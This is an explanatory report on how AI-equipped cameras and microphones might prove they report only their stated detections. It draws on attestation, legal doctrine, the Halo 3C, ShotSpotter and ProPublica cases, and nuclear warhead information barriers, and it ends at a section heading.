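# How an AI-powered sensor could prove that it reports only what it is meant to detect

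## What a narrow sensor would have to prove

Cameras and microphones increasingly contain a chip that runs an AI model. The model examines each image or stretch of sound as it arrives and reports a conclusion, such as that someone has fired a gun, someone has entered a room, or two people are fighting. Vendors sell many of these devices as narrow detectors, so a school or city can buy a gunshot alarm that is not, on paper, a recording system. But a microphone that picks up gunshots also picks up conversation, and a camera captures every face in front of it. Whether the device reports only its stated detections depends on how its software and circuits process the signal, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

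Suppose a city mounts a camera above a public square. The vendor states that the camera sends only one kind of message, "violence detected", with a time and a place, and that no picture ever leaves it. In this report, the operator is whoever installs and runs a sensor, such as a school, a police force or, in this case, the city. A bystander is anyone within the sensor's range who did not choose it and does not control it, such as a person crossing the square. Bystanders have at best a sign on a pole to inform them about the camera, while the operator has a contract and perhaps a technical manual.

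### From the lens to the network

Light passes through the lens to an image sensor, which turns it into an array of numbers many times a second and writes them to memory. A processor cleans up the picture and feeds it to the model, which computes a score for violence. Ordinary code compares the score with a threshold and, if the score is high enough, composes an alert. Networking software passes the alert to a cable or a radio. Firmware, which is software stored on a device to run its hardware, controls all these steps.

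So the full picture sits in memory for at least a moment, and in most designs nothing isolates it from other software. *Machine Learning Sensors* (Warden, Stewart and colleagues, 2022) explains that developers usually compile the operating system, the network code and the application into a single program, and any part of that program can read the raw sensor data. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden recording function therefore has to examine all the software on the device, including third-party network code, and a later update can void the audit.

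The sensor could reveal more than it is meant to in several ways. Firmware could send frames over the network alongside the alerts, or save them to storage for someone to collect. The model could identify people in the square as well as detect whether they are fighting, and the alert could include their identities. Information could also leak without an extra message, through a covert channel or a side channel. A covert channel sends information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of alerts. A side channel is an unintended physical leak, such as power use or memory traffic, that someone close to the device could measure.

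A tight limit on a sensor's output protects pictures far better than it protects identities. A camera that sent one yes-or-no value every second could carry at most 86,400 bits a day. At that rate, a 12-megapixel picture would take more than four months to send, even in pure black and white at one bit per pixel. But 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and the camera could send them in about half a minute.

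### A setting is not an inability

It is easy to miss the difference between a camera that cannot send pictures and one whose vendor only promises that it will not, and many products fall somewhere between the two.

Sony (2020) announced what it called the first image sensors with AI processing on the chip itself. A pixel chip of about 12.3 megapixels sits on top of a logic chip that runs the model, and the sensor can output metadata, a description of what the model found, in place of the image. Sony presented this as a way to minimise privacy concerns, and it does avoid sending the image to another processor. But the same announcement says customers can select other output formats, including the raw image, a processed colour image and a cropped region of interest. Customers can also rewrite the model. Sony gives the example of a shop camera that switches from mapping where visitors gather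 to identifying consumer behaviour. With this chip in metadata mode, the camera over the square would send no pictures, but whoever controls the configuration could quickly change that without people in the square seeing any difference.

Warden and colleagues propose a sensor that comes much closer to being unable to report anything else. Their person detector has three electrical connections: power, ground, and one signal pin that goes high while a person is present. The camera and its processor sit behind those pins, so the rest of the product never receives an image. The design also leaves out networking and any means of updating the software. An inspector can then confirm a good deal from the parts alone, because a microcontroller without Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a cellular radio cannot join a network whatever its code contains, though they add that high confidence may still require reading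 the source code. The drawback is that nobody can repair a model whose accuracy decays as conditions change. They accept this and rank the privacy guarantee above it. The drawback would probably be more serious for a violence detector than for a light switch, since a false alarm brings police.

Products on sale still commonly rely on promises about what they record. One example is the Halo 3C, a vape detector with microphones, which schools install. open-opticon's *Verifiable sensing · OP-TEE remote attestation*, the web page of an open-source audio sensor, objects that "We don't record you" is a sentence in a policy document, and that the people given this promise cannot inspect the firmware or tell what an update changed.

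### The five claims

The vendor's statement about the square breaks into five separate claims. Evidence for one often leaves the others open.

1. Which code runs: the camera runs the firmware and model that the vendor published or an auditor examined, and not some variant.
2. The input came from this sensor: the model examined light from the lens over the square, and not a stored clip or a feed from elsewhere.
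3. The device computed the output as stated: the alert, or the absence of one, is the result of running that model on that input.
4. Nothing else leaves: no picture, sound, identity or hidden signal goes out inside the alerts or beside them.
5. Updates will not change this: what holds today will hold after the next firmware version.

For privacy, the most important claim is that nothing else leaves the camera, which is hard to prove because it is a negative. A signed alert is evidence about that alert, but it cannot show that the camera sent no second message by another route. The claims about input and computation matter more to someone who fears a false accusation, since a fabricated alert could send officers to the square. These claims can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. A project proposal, *Trusted Camera Attestation on Open Hardware*, points out that many schemes sign a picture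 only after it has passed through untrusted software, so the signature shows what the software produced but is little evidence of what the sensor captured.

### Who needs convincing, and who might cheat

Operators, regulators and bystanders all have reason to want evidence, but bystanders can't make the checks that the other two can. An operator can open the case and watch the network traffic. A regulator can demand source code and send a unit to a laboratory, but then has to trust that the other units match it.

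Sound engineering is not enough to earn the trust of the people being watched. *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security* (2026) reports that many people distrust the mute button on a smart speaker, and that this distrust can persist even when the button fully blocks the microphone, because it does not make clear how it works. Many owners turn off the speaker's power instead, but people under a city's camera cannot do that. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a similar lack of trust among bystanders to camera glasses, regardless of the actual level of protection. Most bystanders would probably rely on a newspaper or a civil liberties group to check the sensor for them, which works only if the evidence is public.

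Four parties might cheat. The vendor could ship firmware that differs from the audited version, perhaps to gather training data. The operator has physical access for years, and a police force may badly want footage after a serious crime. An intruder could break in over the network. The chip maker designs the circuits and often controls the keys that the other guarantees depend on. A guarantee's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, and any party whose work is part of that base can break the guarantee.

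Ordinary device security protects the owner from intruders, but a narrow sensor also has to guard against misuse by its owner. A design that keeps hackers out of a city's camera may do nothing to stop the city from making the camera report more than it is meant to.

### Four kinds of evidence

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software a device is running. The device's hardware computes and signs a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the installed software (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes). The checker compares this hash with that of the published version. The signing key is often kept in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a chip isolated from the rest of the device's software. A proof of execution also shows that a given function ran to completion and produced a given output.

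An attestation also has to be fresh. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, explains that an attacker who had compromised one session could otherwise reuse its attestation indefinitely on a fake server, and users would send their messages there. Meta fixed the flaw by tying each attestation to a single connection. Attestation also mostly shifts trust rather than removing the need for it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a cloud company's attestation service replaces the hardware's claim with the company's own signature, which customers cannot verify independently.

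A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. The camera could use one to show that the published model outputs "violence" for a picture that stays secret. The checker would not have to trust the processor that ran the model. However, the proof does not stop the camera from also sending the picture.

An output limit restricts what can leave the device, such as by allowing only one pin, a few bytes or a capped rate. A strict version used in arms control is the information barrier, equipment that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only an agreed result, usually yes or no. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a similar approach in software, where an auditing program inside a TEE examines private data, answers a verifier's questions, and reaches a verdict of true, false, unsure or error, with a signed record of the exchange.

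Open audit means publishing the source code, and sometimes the hardware designs, so that anyone can examine them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed this kind of public inspection. Reading the source helps only if the device runs software built from it. A reproducible build addresses this by letting anyone compile the published code into exactly the file the device runs. For example, open-opticon's *Transparency dashboard* reports that two separate copies of its source produced byte-identical files. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only list of software versions, makes a secret version detectable, including one delivered as an update.

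### The dog at the airport

The U.S. Supreme Court provided a well-known legal model for a search that reveals only one fact in *United States v. Place* (1983). Federal agents had taken a traveller's suitcases to Kennedy Airport for a narcotics dog to sniff. The dog reacted to one of them, and the agents got a warrant and found cocaine. The Court threw the evidence out because the agents had held the luggage for 90 minutes before the sniff. But it also held that the sniff itself was not a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The sniff did not require anyone to open the bag, and it "discloses only the presence or absence of narcotics, a contraband item". The majority knew of no other procedure so limited. Justice Brennan, who agreed only with the result, argued that a dog gives police a sense they never had, and so intrudes more than a device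 that sharpens their own.

The same court upheld the reasoning in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), about a dog at a traffic stop, and distinguished it from a 2001 case in which police had pointed a thermal imager at a house, because the imager could detect lawful activity inside. An AI camera's output resembles the dog's, but its hardware can reveal far more than the imager could. Proof of narrowness therefore matters a great deal if the legal test is what reaches the police, but a software restriction may not help if the test is what the device could detect. *Technology's Role in Security and Privacy* (2011) argued that airport scanners that showed travellers' bodies failed the dog-sniff standard because they exposed innocent and embarrassing information along with any contraband.

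Justice Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited tests in which dogs gave false positives between 12.5% and 60% of the time. FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Upholds Suspicionless Dog Sniffs* replies that accuracy is irrelevant, because if one alert in four is wrong, the officer still learns only that drugs are 75% likely. That is true of the alert itself, but Souter was also concerned that officers then open the trunk and see everything in it. Similarly, if each "violence detected" message lets the operator switch on live video, the false alarm rate determines how often the operator sees people who did nothing.

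In a 2018 talk at Effective Altruism Global, Ben Garfinkel extended the analogy to software, which can screen data so that people don't have to look at it. He also noted that the owner of a bag can see that a dog checked it and hear whether the dog barked. People under a camera in a square can't tell whether software or a person is checking the footage, or whether it has raised an alert, so they need another form of assurance. Garfinkel pointed to Joshua Kroll's work on using zero-knowledge proofs to show that an authority is still following an approved procedure.

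### From unseen footage to structured transparency

Computer vision researchers reached a similar position. *Trusting the Computer in Computer Vision* (Chen, Biglari-Abhari and Wang, 2017) proposed that ideally no person should ever see surveillance footage, only processed outputs. The paper called this "privacy-affirming", in contrast to "privacy-aware" systems that blur faces. Blurring fails whenever the software misses a face, and clothing, time and place may identify someone anyway. In the paper's example, a city-centre camera films a person walking into an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting. A human operator cannot help noticing this, but a program that looks only for crime need not detect it. The paper also lists a violent action as a possible trigger for recording.

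The proposal has two limits that matter for the square. First, it suits uses in which nobody needs the footage afterwards, but Chen and colleagues concede that most large camera networks serve public safety or law enforcement, where courts expect video. Second, they concede that no such framework can fully protect against malicious individuals, companies or states. The proposal relies on people trusting the computer. Chen and colleagues suggest certification and audits to earn that trust, but they offer no way for a bystander to check whether a system does what its operator claims.

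Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, supplied a general vocabulary. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen flow of information: who can know what, when, and what they can do with it. Bomb-sniffing dogs and secret ballots are among their examples. They divide the task into five parts:

- Input privacy: someone can process information without seeing it.
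- Output privacy: the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the hidden input.
- Input verification: the recipient can check that the information came from a trusted source.
- Output verification: the recipient can check how the processing was done.
- Flow governance: everyone with a stake has guarantees about who can change the arrangement.

For the camera, the two privacy parts correspond roughly to the claim that nothing else leaves it, and flow governance to the claim about updates. The two verification parts cover the code, the source of the image and the computation.

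Trask and colleagues also describe three problems that make narrow disclosure hard. The copy problem is that once someone shares information, the recipient can reuse it at will. The bundling problem is that a useful fact usually comes attached to others. For example, surveillance video used to establish whether a suspect was in one place also shows a great deal of irrelevant and possibly invasive material. The recursive oversight problem is that a trusted overseer, hired to look at everything and report only the relevant fact, becomes a new party who knows too much. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, add the edit problem, which is that a recipient cannot tell whether the holder altered the information before passing it on. A camera that sends only an alert separates the fact from the footage,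 but it makes the edit problem worse because the city no longer has a picture to check the alert against.

Trask and colleagues credit the name "structured transparency" to Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes on emerging technologies. In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) argues that societies can protect themselves against threats such as bioterrorism without invasive surveillance. In his sketch, AI systems inside a secure boundary read rich data but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators get a limited number of queries, each tied to a case, and substantial evidence allows more, much as a subpoena would. The cap on queries blocks mass surveillance. He grants that complexity, reliability and trust become harder problems as such systems grow.

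Even if the engineering works perfectly, the rich data still flows into the system, and whoever sets the filter decides what counts as a threat. Trask and colleagues raise this objection to their own framework when they ask for whom an "ideal" flow is ideal. In his dissent, Souter also worries about scale. If a narrow sniff is not a search, police may sweep every parked car and every pedestrian without suspicion. A camera over a square likewise examines everyone who passes, all day. A city could prove all five claims about a model that detects fighting, then openly approve a new one that detects people carrying placards, and prove the claims again. Drexler's answer is to require several parties to approve sensitive changes and to let overseers revoke access. The dispute then becomes who those parties and overseers should be, and they may not include the people in the square.

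## School and street sensors whose limits rested on a promise

The Halo 3C vape detector is a real product sold with a promise similar to that of the hypothetical camera over the square. Pelco, a security company that markets the Halo line, advertises alerts in "privacy zones" without visual or audio recording, and counts more than 10,000 organisations as users. Until August 2025, people in those zones had little more than the manufacturer's word that they were not being recorded.

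### A vape detector with two microphones

The Halo 3C is a sensor that looks like a smoke detector. Motorola Solutions (2023) bought its developer, IPVideo, and recommended it for places where cameras are unsuitable, such as restrooms, classrooms, hospital rooms and hotel rooms. Its gas and particle sensors detect vaping, and it has a separate alert for THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. Two microphones support other alerts, including those for gunshots, "aggression" and spoken keywords. The specification in Access Comms' *HALO Smart Sensor* labels the microphones "Audio Analysis Only" and rules out recording the live stream.

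A ban on recording still allows a sensor to send live sound out of the room. SEN's *HALO 3C New Features* describes two-way audio that connects people near the device with security staff, either after someone speaks the emergency keyword or through a phone app. According to the same article, the sensor does not record audio. But a student in the bathroom would probably object to a guard listening live as much as to a recording.

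### What two researchers found inside

Reynaldo Vasquez-Garcia was 16 when he noticed the devices while exploring the Wi-Fi network at his high school near Portland, according to 404 Media's *It Looks Like a School Vape Detector*. A new one cost more than $1,200, so he waited until one appeared on eBay. He and another hacker, who goes by nyx, took it apart and presented their findings on 8 August 2025 at the hacking conference DEF CON. In the abstract of their talk, *Unmasking the Snitch Puck* (Reynaldo and nyx, 2025), they said they would release a copy of the device's file system, which would let other people check the findings.

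Notebookcheck's *Next-gen school smoke detector sparks privacy concerns with embedded microphones* (2025) summarises three weaknesses in the Halo. The device had no secure boot, which is a check at start-up that the software comes from the manufacturer. Its login did not stop an attacker from guessing passwords repeatedly. It also installed firmware updates without properly checking who had made them. Together, these weaknesses let someone who could reach a Halo over the local network take control of it and replace its software. The researchers showed that an attacker could turn it into an audio bug.

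They found no use of the microphones beyond what the manufacturer had described, which is good evidence that the firmware they examined stayed within the promised limits. However, they had to buy a unit and extract its software to learn this, and their finding applies only to the version they had. A school administrator, a police officer or a student with network access could have installed different software on another unit, and the people beneath it would have seen no difference.

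Motorola responded before the talk with a *Security Advisory* (2025), published on 4 August, in which it called the flaws critical and confirmed that an attacker could get past the login and install malicious firmware. It said it knew of no case of this happening to a customer. Its notice to customers, *Critical Firmware Update for HALO 2/3 Devices* (2025), promised that devices connected to its cloud would receive the fix automatically before 8 August. The automatic update skipped customers who had opted out, and administrators had to install the fix by hand on devices outside the cloud. Motorola advised everyone to keep the sensors off networks that the public can use.

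Neither document suggests that the fix was incomplete, but a student had no way to find out whether the school had installed it. Remote attestation could in principle show this. The update also blocked any return to earlier firmware, which stops an attacker from restoring the vulnerable version but also stops an operator from going back if a new version does more than the school wanted. Motorola bundled the repair with new functions, including support for an occupancy sensor and a link to emergency management software. HaloDetect's *Halo Sensors Firmware* lists a newer version from May 2026, so the firmware the researchers examined is now several releases old.

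The sealed person detector that Warden and colleagues proposed would have closed off this kind of attack, at the price of any later repair.

Motorola has since strengthened the hardware. The March 2026 datasheet from Avigilon, a Motorola brand, describes a successor called the Halo 4 with secure boot, signed and encrypted firmware, and a hardware switch that enables or disables the microphone. Signing should prevent strangers from installing their own software, but Motorola can still install whatever it likes. Encryption may make it harder for outsiders to repeat Reynaldo and nyx's examination. The switch could offer the best protection if it physically cuts the circuit and people in the room can see its position, but the datasheet specifies neither.

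### Gunshot microphones that kept days of sound

The company that makes ShotSpotter, a network of street microphones that detects gunfire, also runs it. The company decides how much sound the sensors keep and who hears it, so it can change those limits without hacking the sensors.

The company operates the system, and the police are its customers. Company staff mount the microphones on buildings and lampposts, usually 20 to 30 feet up. Software picks out loud sounds that start and stop suddenly. If three sensors register one at the same time, the system calculates where it came from and notifies a review centre, where employees listen to short clips and decide whether they hear gunfire. If they do, the police receive the location and one clip, typically within a minute of the shot.

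In February 2019, Toronto's police decided against ShotSpotter after people in the city raised privacy concerns. The company then asked the Policing Project, a non-profit at New York University School of Law, to examine its privacy practices. The Policing Project's *Privacy Audit & Assessment of ShotSpotter, Inc.'s Gunshot Detection Technology* (2019) found that each sensor stored the last 72 hours of sound, including any speech that reached the microphone. The company kept this buffer so its staff could search for shots the software had missed. Police asked for these searches three or four times a day.

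The auditors nevertheless judged the risk of voice surveillance "extremely low in practice", mainly because the sensors constantly overwrote the stored sound and police could not access it. But the limit on police access was fairly recent. Before 2012, police agencies reviewed and downloaded the audio themselves. They lost that control when the company changed its technology and business model.

The Policing Project made 11 recommendations. Those that bear most directly on what could leave a sensor were:

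- Cut the stored sound from 72 hours to 30, since police report most missed shots within that time.
- Include at most one second of sound before and after the gunfire in every clip. For missed shots, the company had been giving police up to two seconds before and four after.
- Refuse police requests for extra audio, and fight subpoenas for it.
- Keep the exact locations of sensors from police, who might otherwise treat a nearby microphone as they would a security camera.
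- Restrict which employees can reach stored audio, log every download, and require a supervisor's approval for downloads longer than a minute.

The company agreed to nearly all of the recommendations, and even some executives lost access to the audio. It would not rule out placing sensors at sensitive sites such as public housing, places of worship, clinics and schools, and offered only to make reasonable efforts to avoid them. According to the ABA Journal, excluding these sites was the only recommendation the company did not adopt.

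These were improvements, but most were rules for the company's own staff. The shorter buffer was a change to the device, but the company made it by sending a software update to sensors across the country and could lengthen the buffer again the same way. The auditors also conceded that a corporate policy of resisting subpoenas would not necessarily prevail in court. They considered recommending no stored audio at all, which would have removed most of the problem, but they thought searching the audio for missed shots was too valuable to give up.

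The audit's independence and methods also limit how far readers can rely on it. The Policing Project disclosed that ShotSpotter had given it unrestricted funding since 2018 and paid for the audit, and that the company's chief executive sat on its advisory board. The Policing Project kept editorial control and had broad access to documents and staff, although contracts prevented the company from naming every outside party that received its data. The auditors read policies, interviewed employees and visited the review centre. They do not describe testing a sensor's software or checking that the units on lampposts matched the description they were given. Even so, the NYPD (2026) added the "extremely low" finding to its policy on ShotSpotter more than six years after the audit.

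### When the recordings reached court

By the time of the audit, ShotSpotter recordings of voices had already featured in murder cases. In 2007 a sensor in East Oakland recorded Tyrone Lyles, dying from a gunshot wound, asking "Ar" why he had done it. Splinter's *Is NYC's new gunshot detection system recording private conversations?* reports that prosecutors used the recording in court and that it helped convict his killer.

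In New Bedford, Massachusetts, a gunshot sensor recorded a loud argument around the time of a fatal shooting. A writer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had never objected to gunshot detectors, believing they could not detect conversations, but this case cast doubt on that. The voices were potentially useful to both sides. According to Privacy SOS, a lawyer for one of the two defendants told a reporter that someone could be heard shouting "No, Jason!", which might help his client. The lawyer for the other defendant, Jason Denison, planned to challenge the recording under the state's wiretapping law.

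The challenge succeeded, and the jury would not hear the recording. In *Commonwealth v. Denison* (2015), a Massachusetts judge found that Denison could not reasonably expect privacy for an argument that neighbours and passers-by could hear. But the judge also found that the sensor had secretly intercepted speech, which the wiretapping law forbids, and that the interception was wilful because police had directed where the sensors went. The ruling gives some support to the later recommendation that police should not know exact sensor locations, although withholding the locations would not make the microphones any less able to pick up speech.

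ShotSpotter had acknowledged three such "edge cases" among three million detected incidents over a decade, according to a law review article that the Policing Project cites. Even if that count is right, the design made it likely that clips would sometimes record shouting, because they include the moments just before and after a shooting, when people often shout. Limiting clips to one second before and after the gunfire reduces how much speech they can contain, but does little to exclude shouting between shots.

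Courts have also had to consider whether the system computed its output as stated. Mazzone (2025), in *When Technology Testifies*, describes the Massachusetts case of Lee Manuel Rios. ShotSpotter's automatic report placed five shots 200 to 300 yards from the victim's body. Police requested a more detailed report, and after undocumented discussions with them, an employee recalibrated the data by hand. The new report placed the shots at the address where officers had found the body. The company refused to disclose how the recalibration worked.

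The new location may well have been correct. Other evidence pointed to the same street, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2025 because the case against Rios was overwhelming without ShotSpotter. But the defence could not repeat the calculation. A signature on the final report would not have helped, because the defence needed to know which parts came from the software, which came from the employee, and what he had done.

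ShotSpotter audio continues to reach juries. SoundThinking, the company now behind the system, promotes a June 2026 verdict in Washington, DC, in *ShotSpotter Audio Evidence Helps Secure Murder Conviction* (2026). The important sound in that case was three distinct bursts of gunfire. A SoundThinking employee authenticated the recording, so the jury relied on the company's testimony that the sound came from its sensor.

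### New tasks for microphones already on the wall

A software update can also add functions to a sensor. In 2020, IPVideo announced that firmware 2.0, a free download, would add gunshot and spoken-keyword detection to an earlier Halo. Someone under attack could shout a phrase such as "HALO HELP" to alert security, according to Security World's *HALO IOT Smart Sensor Releases New Features Including Spoken Key Word Alerting*. The release also introduced a tool for managing hundreds of devices and sending updates to all of them. A vape detector that a school had already bought could therefore start recognising speech without any new hardware.

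The keyword feature lets a patient or student in danger call for help in a room where a camera would be unacceptable, and IPVideo said the device still recorded no audio. But the software now has to process speech continuously to detect the keyword, which people who accepted the sensor as an air-quality monitor had not agreed to.

Flock Safety, another American company that sells gunshot microphones to police, announced in 2025 that its microphones would also flag human distress. To do this, the software has to analyse human voices, which a gunshot detector can discard as noise, and infer how the speaker feels or what is happening to them. The ACLU writer had accepted gunshot detectors on the grounds that they could not detect conversations, but that reason would be much weaker for a microphone that sorts voices. A city council that approved the hardware for gunfire may never vote on the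 new use, because it requires no new installation.

Some expansions of this kind come with a new product rather than an update. Avigilon's Halo 4 ships with alerts for screams, breaking glass, car alarms and metal crashes as well as gunshots and keywords. A buyer can at least read that list before signing a contract. Sensors already in place would have equivalent protection if no new detection could start until someone other than the vendor had approved it, and if there were a way to check that this rule was being followed.

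### What counts as aggression

Even if a vendor solved all these problems and a sensor provably sent out only aggression alerts, people could still be wrong about what the alerts mean. In 2019 the newsroom ProPublica tested an aggression detector, software made by the Dutch company Sound Intelligence and run on microphones from Louroe Electronics. According to a copy of ProPublica's main story in the AI Incident Database, hundreds of schools, health care facilities, banks, stores and prisons used the software, including more than 100 in the United States.

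The detector measures features of sound, such as pitch and vocal strain, dozens of times a second. A trained model scores each slice of sound from 0 to 1, and the device raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for long enough. The detector does not consider what anyone is saying.

ProPublica bought one of the microphones, licensed the software, and recorded 40 students aged 15 to 18 at two high schools, one in New York and one in Connecticut (Kao and Gillum, *Methodology*, 2019). The reporters installed recording equipment in the ceiling, as the manufacturer's guidance recommended. They recorded groups playing games such as Pictionary, then pairs of students who acted out fear and anger, sang, and tried to scream aggressively.

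In about two hours of group recordings, the reporters saw no real or simulated aggression, but the detector raised 565 false alarms, or nearly five a minute. Shouts and screams caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42. The tests in pairs showed how poorly the detector separated aggressive sounds from others:

| Sound in the pair tests | Clips | Share that set off the detector |
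|---|---:|---:|
| Aggressive scream or shout | 65 | 46% |
| Other scream or shout | 50 | 34% |
| Laughter | 54 | 30% |
| Singing | 16 | 19% |
| Cough | 11 | 36% |

The detector missed 35 of 65 aggressive screams and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. It also flagged ordinary speech 27 times, always from female students. It often missed high-pitched shrieks. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device might not process the highest frequencies, and that shrieks might resemble the crying babies the company had labelled as non-aggressive in the training data.

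The test has limits. Students acted out the aggression, people at ProPublica judged which screams sounded aggressive enough to count, and a noisy game is a hard case for the detector. Kao and Gillum do not present the false alarm rate as typical of daily use. Sound Intelligence said the detector is a valuable early warning system when customers calibrate it properly and test it in real conditions. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make the detector miss more of the screams it was supposed to catch.

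The results are now seven years old and are little guide to how accurately a current model would tell a cough from a scream. But better recognition would not settle what "aggression" means. Students can shout the same words when joking and when fighting, and someone can make a serious threat quietly. Stanley (2019), writing for the ACLU, had thought the technology so silly that he doubted any police department would buy it, and was dismayed to find schools installing it.

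The same difficulty applies to the camera over the square. "Violence" could include a playful shove, a rough arrest or a man holding back his friend, depending on how someone labelled the training examples. A proof that the camera runs the published model would not show a bystander which of these the vendor counted as violence. To judge that, outsiders would need the definition, the labelled examples or at least error rates measured in similar places. They would also need the threshold, because an operator can change it, and so greatly alter how often the camera raises an alarm, without changing the code.

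### Which claims failed

A claim can fail because somebody shows it to be false, or because nobody outside the company can check it. For the Halo 3C, there is no evidence that sound from any school reached an eavesdropper, but the researchers showed that the device could not prevent it. The other cases failed in different places:

| Case | Claim that failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Halo 3C before the August 2025 fix | Which code runs; nothing else leaves | An attacker on the network could replace the firmware and turn the device into a bug |
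| ShotSpotter's recorded voices | Nothing else leaves | Clips of gunfire also carried speech, which prosecutors sought to use in murder cases |
| ShotSpotter in the Rios case | The device computed the output as stated | An employee changed the location by a method the company would not disclose |
| Halo firmware 2.0 and Flock's distress alerts | Updates will not change this | The companies gave existing types of sensor new tasks that involve analysing voices |
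| Sound Intelligence's aggression detector | None shown to fail | The software could run exactly as designed and still report laughter as aggression |

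## Warhead inspection devices that may show only yes or no

Schools and cities largely took those sensors on trust, but states with nuclear weapons do not trust each other that much. Since the late 1980s, government laboratories have tried to build a sensor that measures a secret object and reveals only whether it is a warhead.

Arms control treaties between the United States and Russia have limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, which inspectors can count without learning what is inside a warhead. If a treaty also covered stored warheads, or required their destruction, inspectors would need a way to tell real warheads from fakes, because a state could present a fake and keep the real one. Radiation could provide this, because every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material. But the gamma rays and neutrons a weapon emits also depend on the amount, type and arrangement of that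 material, which states guard very closely. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that states have used only one radiation detector under a nuclear weapons limitation treaty, a simple neutron counter that inspectors under the New START treaty used to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

An information barrier would allow the more revealing measurement but show inspectors only a pass or fail result, much as the camera over the square is supposed to turn pictures into alerts.

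### Two parties, one device

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain what each side needs from the device. The host, the state that owns the warhead, must be confident that no side channel can leak the measurement, whether by design or through a malfunction. Certification is the process of establishing this. The inspector needs authentication, the process of establishing that the result comes from a true measurement and that the host has no hidden switch for turning a fail into a pass.

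These needs conflict, because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. If the inspectors bring it and keep control of it, the host can't be sure what it stores or transmits. If the host is alone with it before the measurement, the inspectors can't be sure it is still the device they checked. After the measurement, the device may contain secret data, so the inspectors usually can't have it back.

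Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that most projects conclude the host would supply the device. This makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely hard, because a host with a state's resources could tamper with the device in ways that are very difficult to find. A paper in *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of an Institute of Nuclear Materials Management workshop, warned that a manufacturer could alter a chip below the level of its transistors, where no reliable test would detect the change. The alteration could lie dormant until the inspection.

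In the early 2000s, a Russian weapons expert watched a demonstration of such a device at an American laboratory. "All I see is a green LED with a battery connected to it," the expert said, according to *Vintage Verification*, slides by Kütt and Glaser (2017). Glaser had some sympathy with this view. In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*, he said that whoever owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine always show green.

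Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest reversing the roles, so that the inspector supplies a device that both sides use only once. The host would take custody of it in front of the inspector, run the measurement inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and commit to the result, so that it could not change the result later. The host would then own the device and could test it for as long as it liked, or take it apart, before releasing the result. A rigged device could still test for something other than what the two sides had agreed and send that information through its sequence of passes and fails, a covert channel like one hidden in a camera's alerts.

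### Attributes and templates

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as a warhead. The attribute method tests for agreed properties, such as the presence of plutonium or a minimum mass of it. The template method compares the object with a reference that both sides accept as genuine, such as a warhead taken from a randomly chosen missile.

The attribute method needs no reference warhead, but the list of properties discloses something about the design, and any fake that satisfies the list will pass. The method also tends to need detailed data. The UK-Norway Initiative, the first project of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, built a barrier that checked the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. Its detector needed cryogenic cooling and inevitably collected a detailed spectrum, which is a count of gamma rays at each energy. Padilla's poster, *Disarmament Verification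 Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, describes a way to avoid storing a spectrum. Each gamma ray raises, lowers or does not change a running score, depending on its energy, and the device keeps only the score. Padilla reports accuracy of more than 80% with two test materials, and was still working to reduce false positives.

The template method works with simpler, low-resolution detectors and takes minutes, while attribute measurements can take hours. But the template is secret, so someone has to store it safely between inspections. The method also depends on the reference warhead being genuine.

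### Sixteen numbers

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed the best-known template device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), between 1999 and 2001. TRIS descends from a system that the Pantex weapons plant has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in their containers, according to *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020). It sorts gamma rays into 16 energy bins and compares the total in each bin with the template's. The measurement takes 30 to 60 seconds.

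Two processors sit inside an enclosure that would show signs of any tampering. The "red side" handles the secret data, the "black side" runs the display and keypad, and they communicate only by light through pinholes. A camera could similarly separate the processor that reads the pictures from the one that connects to the network.

The hardware was much more complex than the comparison. In their slides, Kütt and Glaser object to its mostly closed design, which included a commercial processor with about four million transistors. Sandia also found faults in the first version. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the part that digitised the detector's signal was outside the protected enclosure, and one internal chip contained data that the software checks did not cover. Sandia moved the digitising part inside the enclosure for the second version.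 *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes the third version, which keeps the template comparison and the divided processors.

Polack and colleagues point out that TRIS first records 1,024 channels and then reduces them to the 16 numbers, so the processor still has access to much more detailed data. They propose reducing the data before it reaches the processor, with a few bins set by physical switches. Data would flow in only one direction, so that a compromised processor could not change how earlier parts behave. A separate output module would pass on only the agreed information.

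### Why use a processor from the 1970s?

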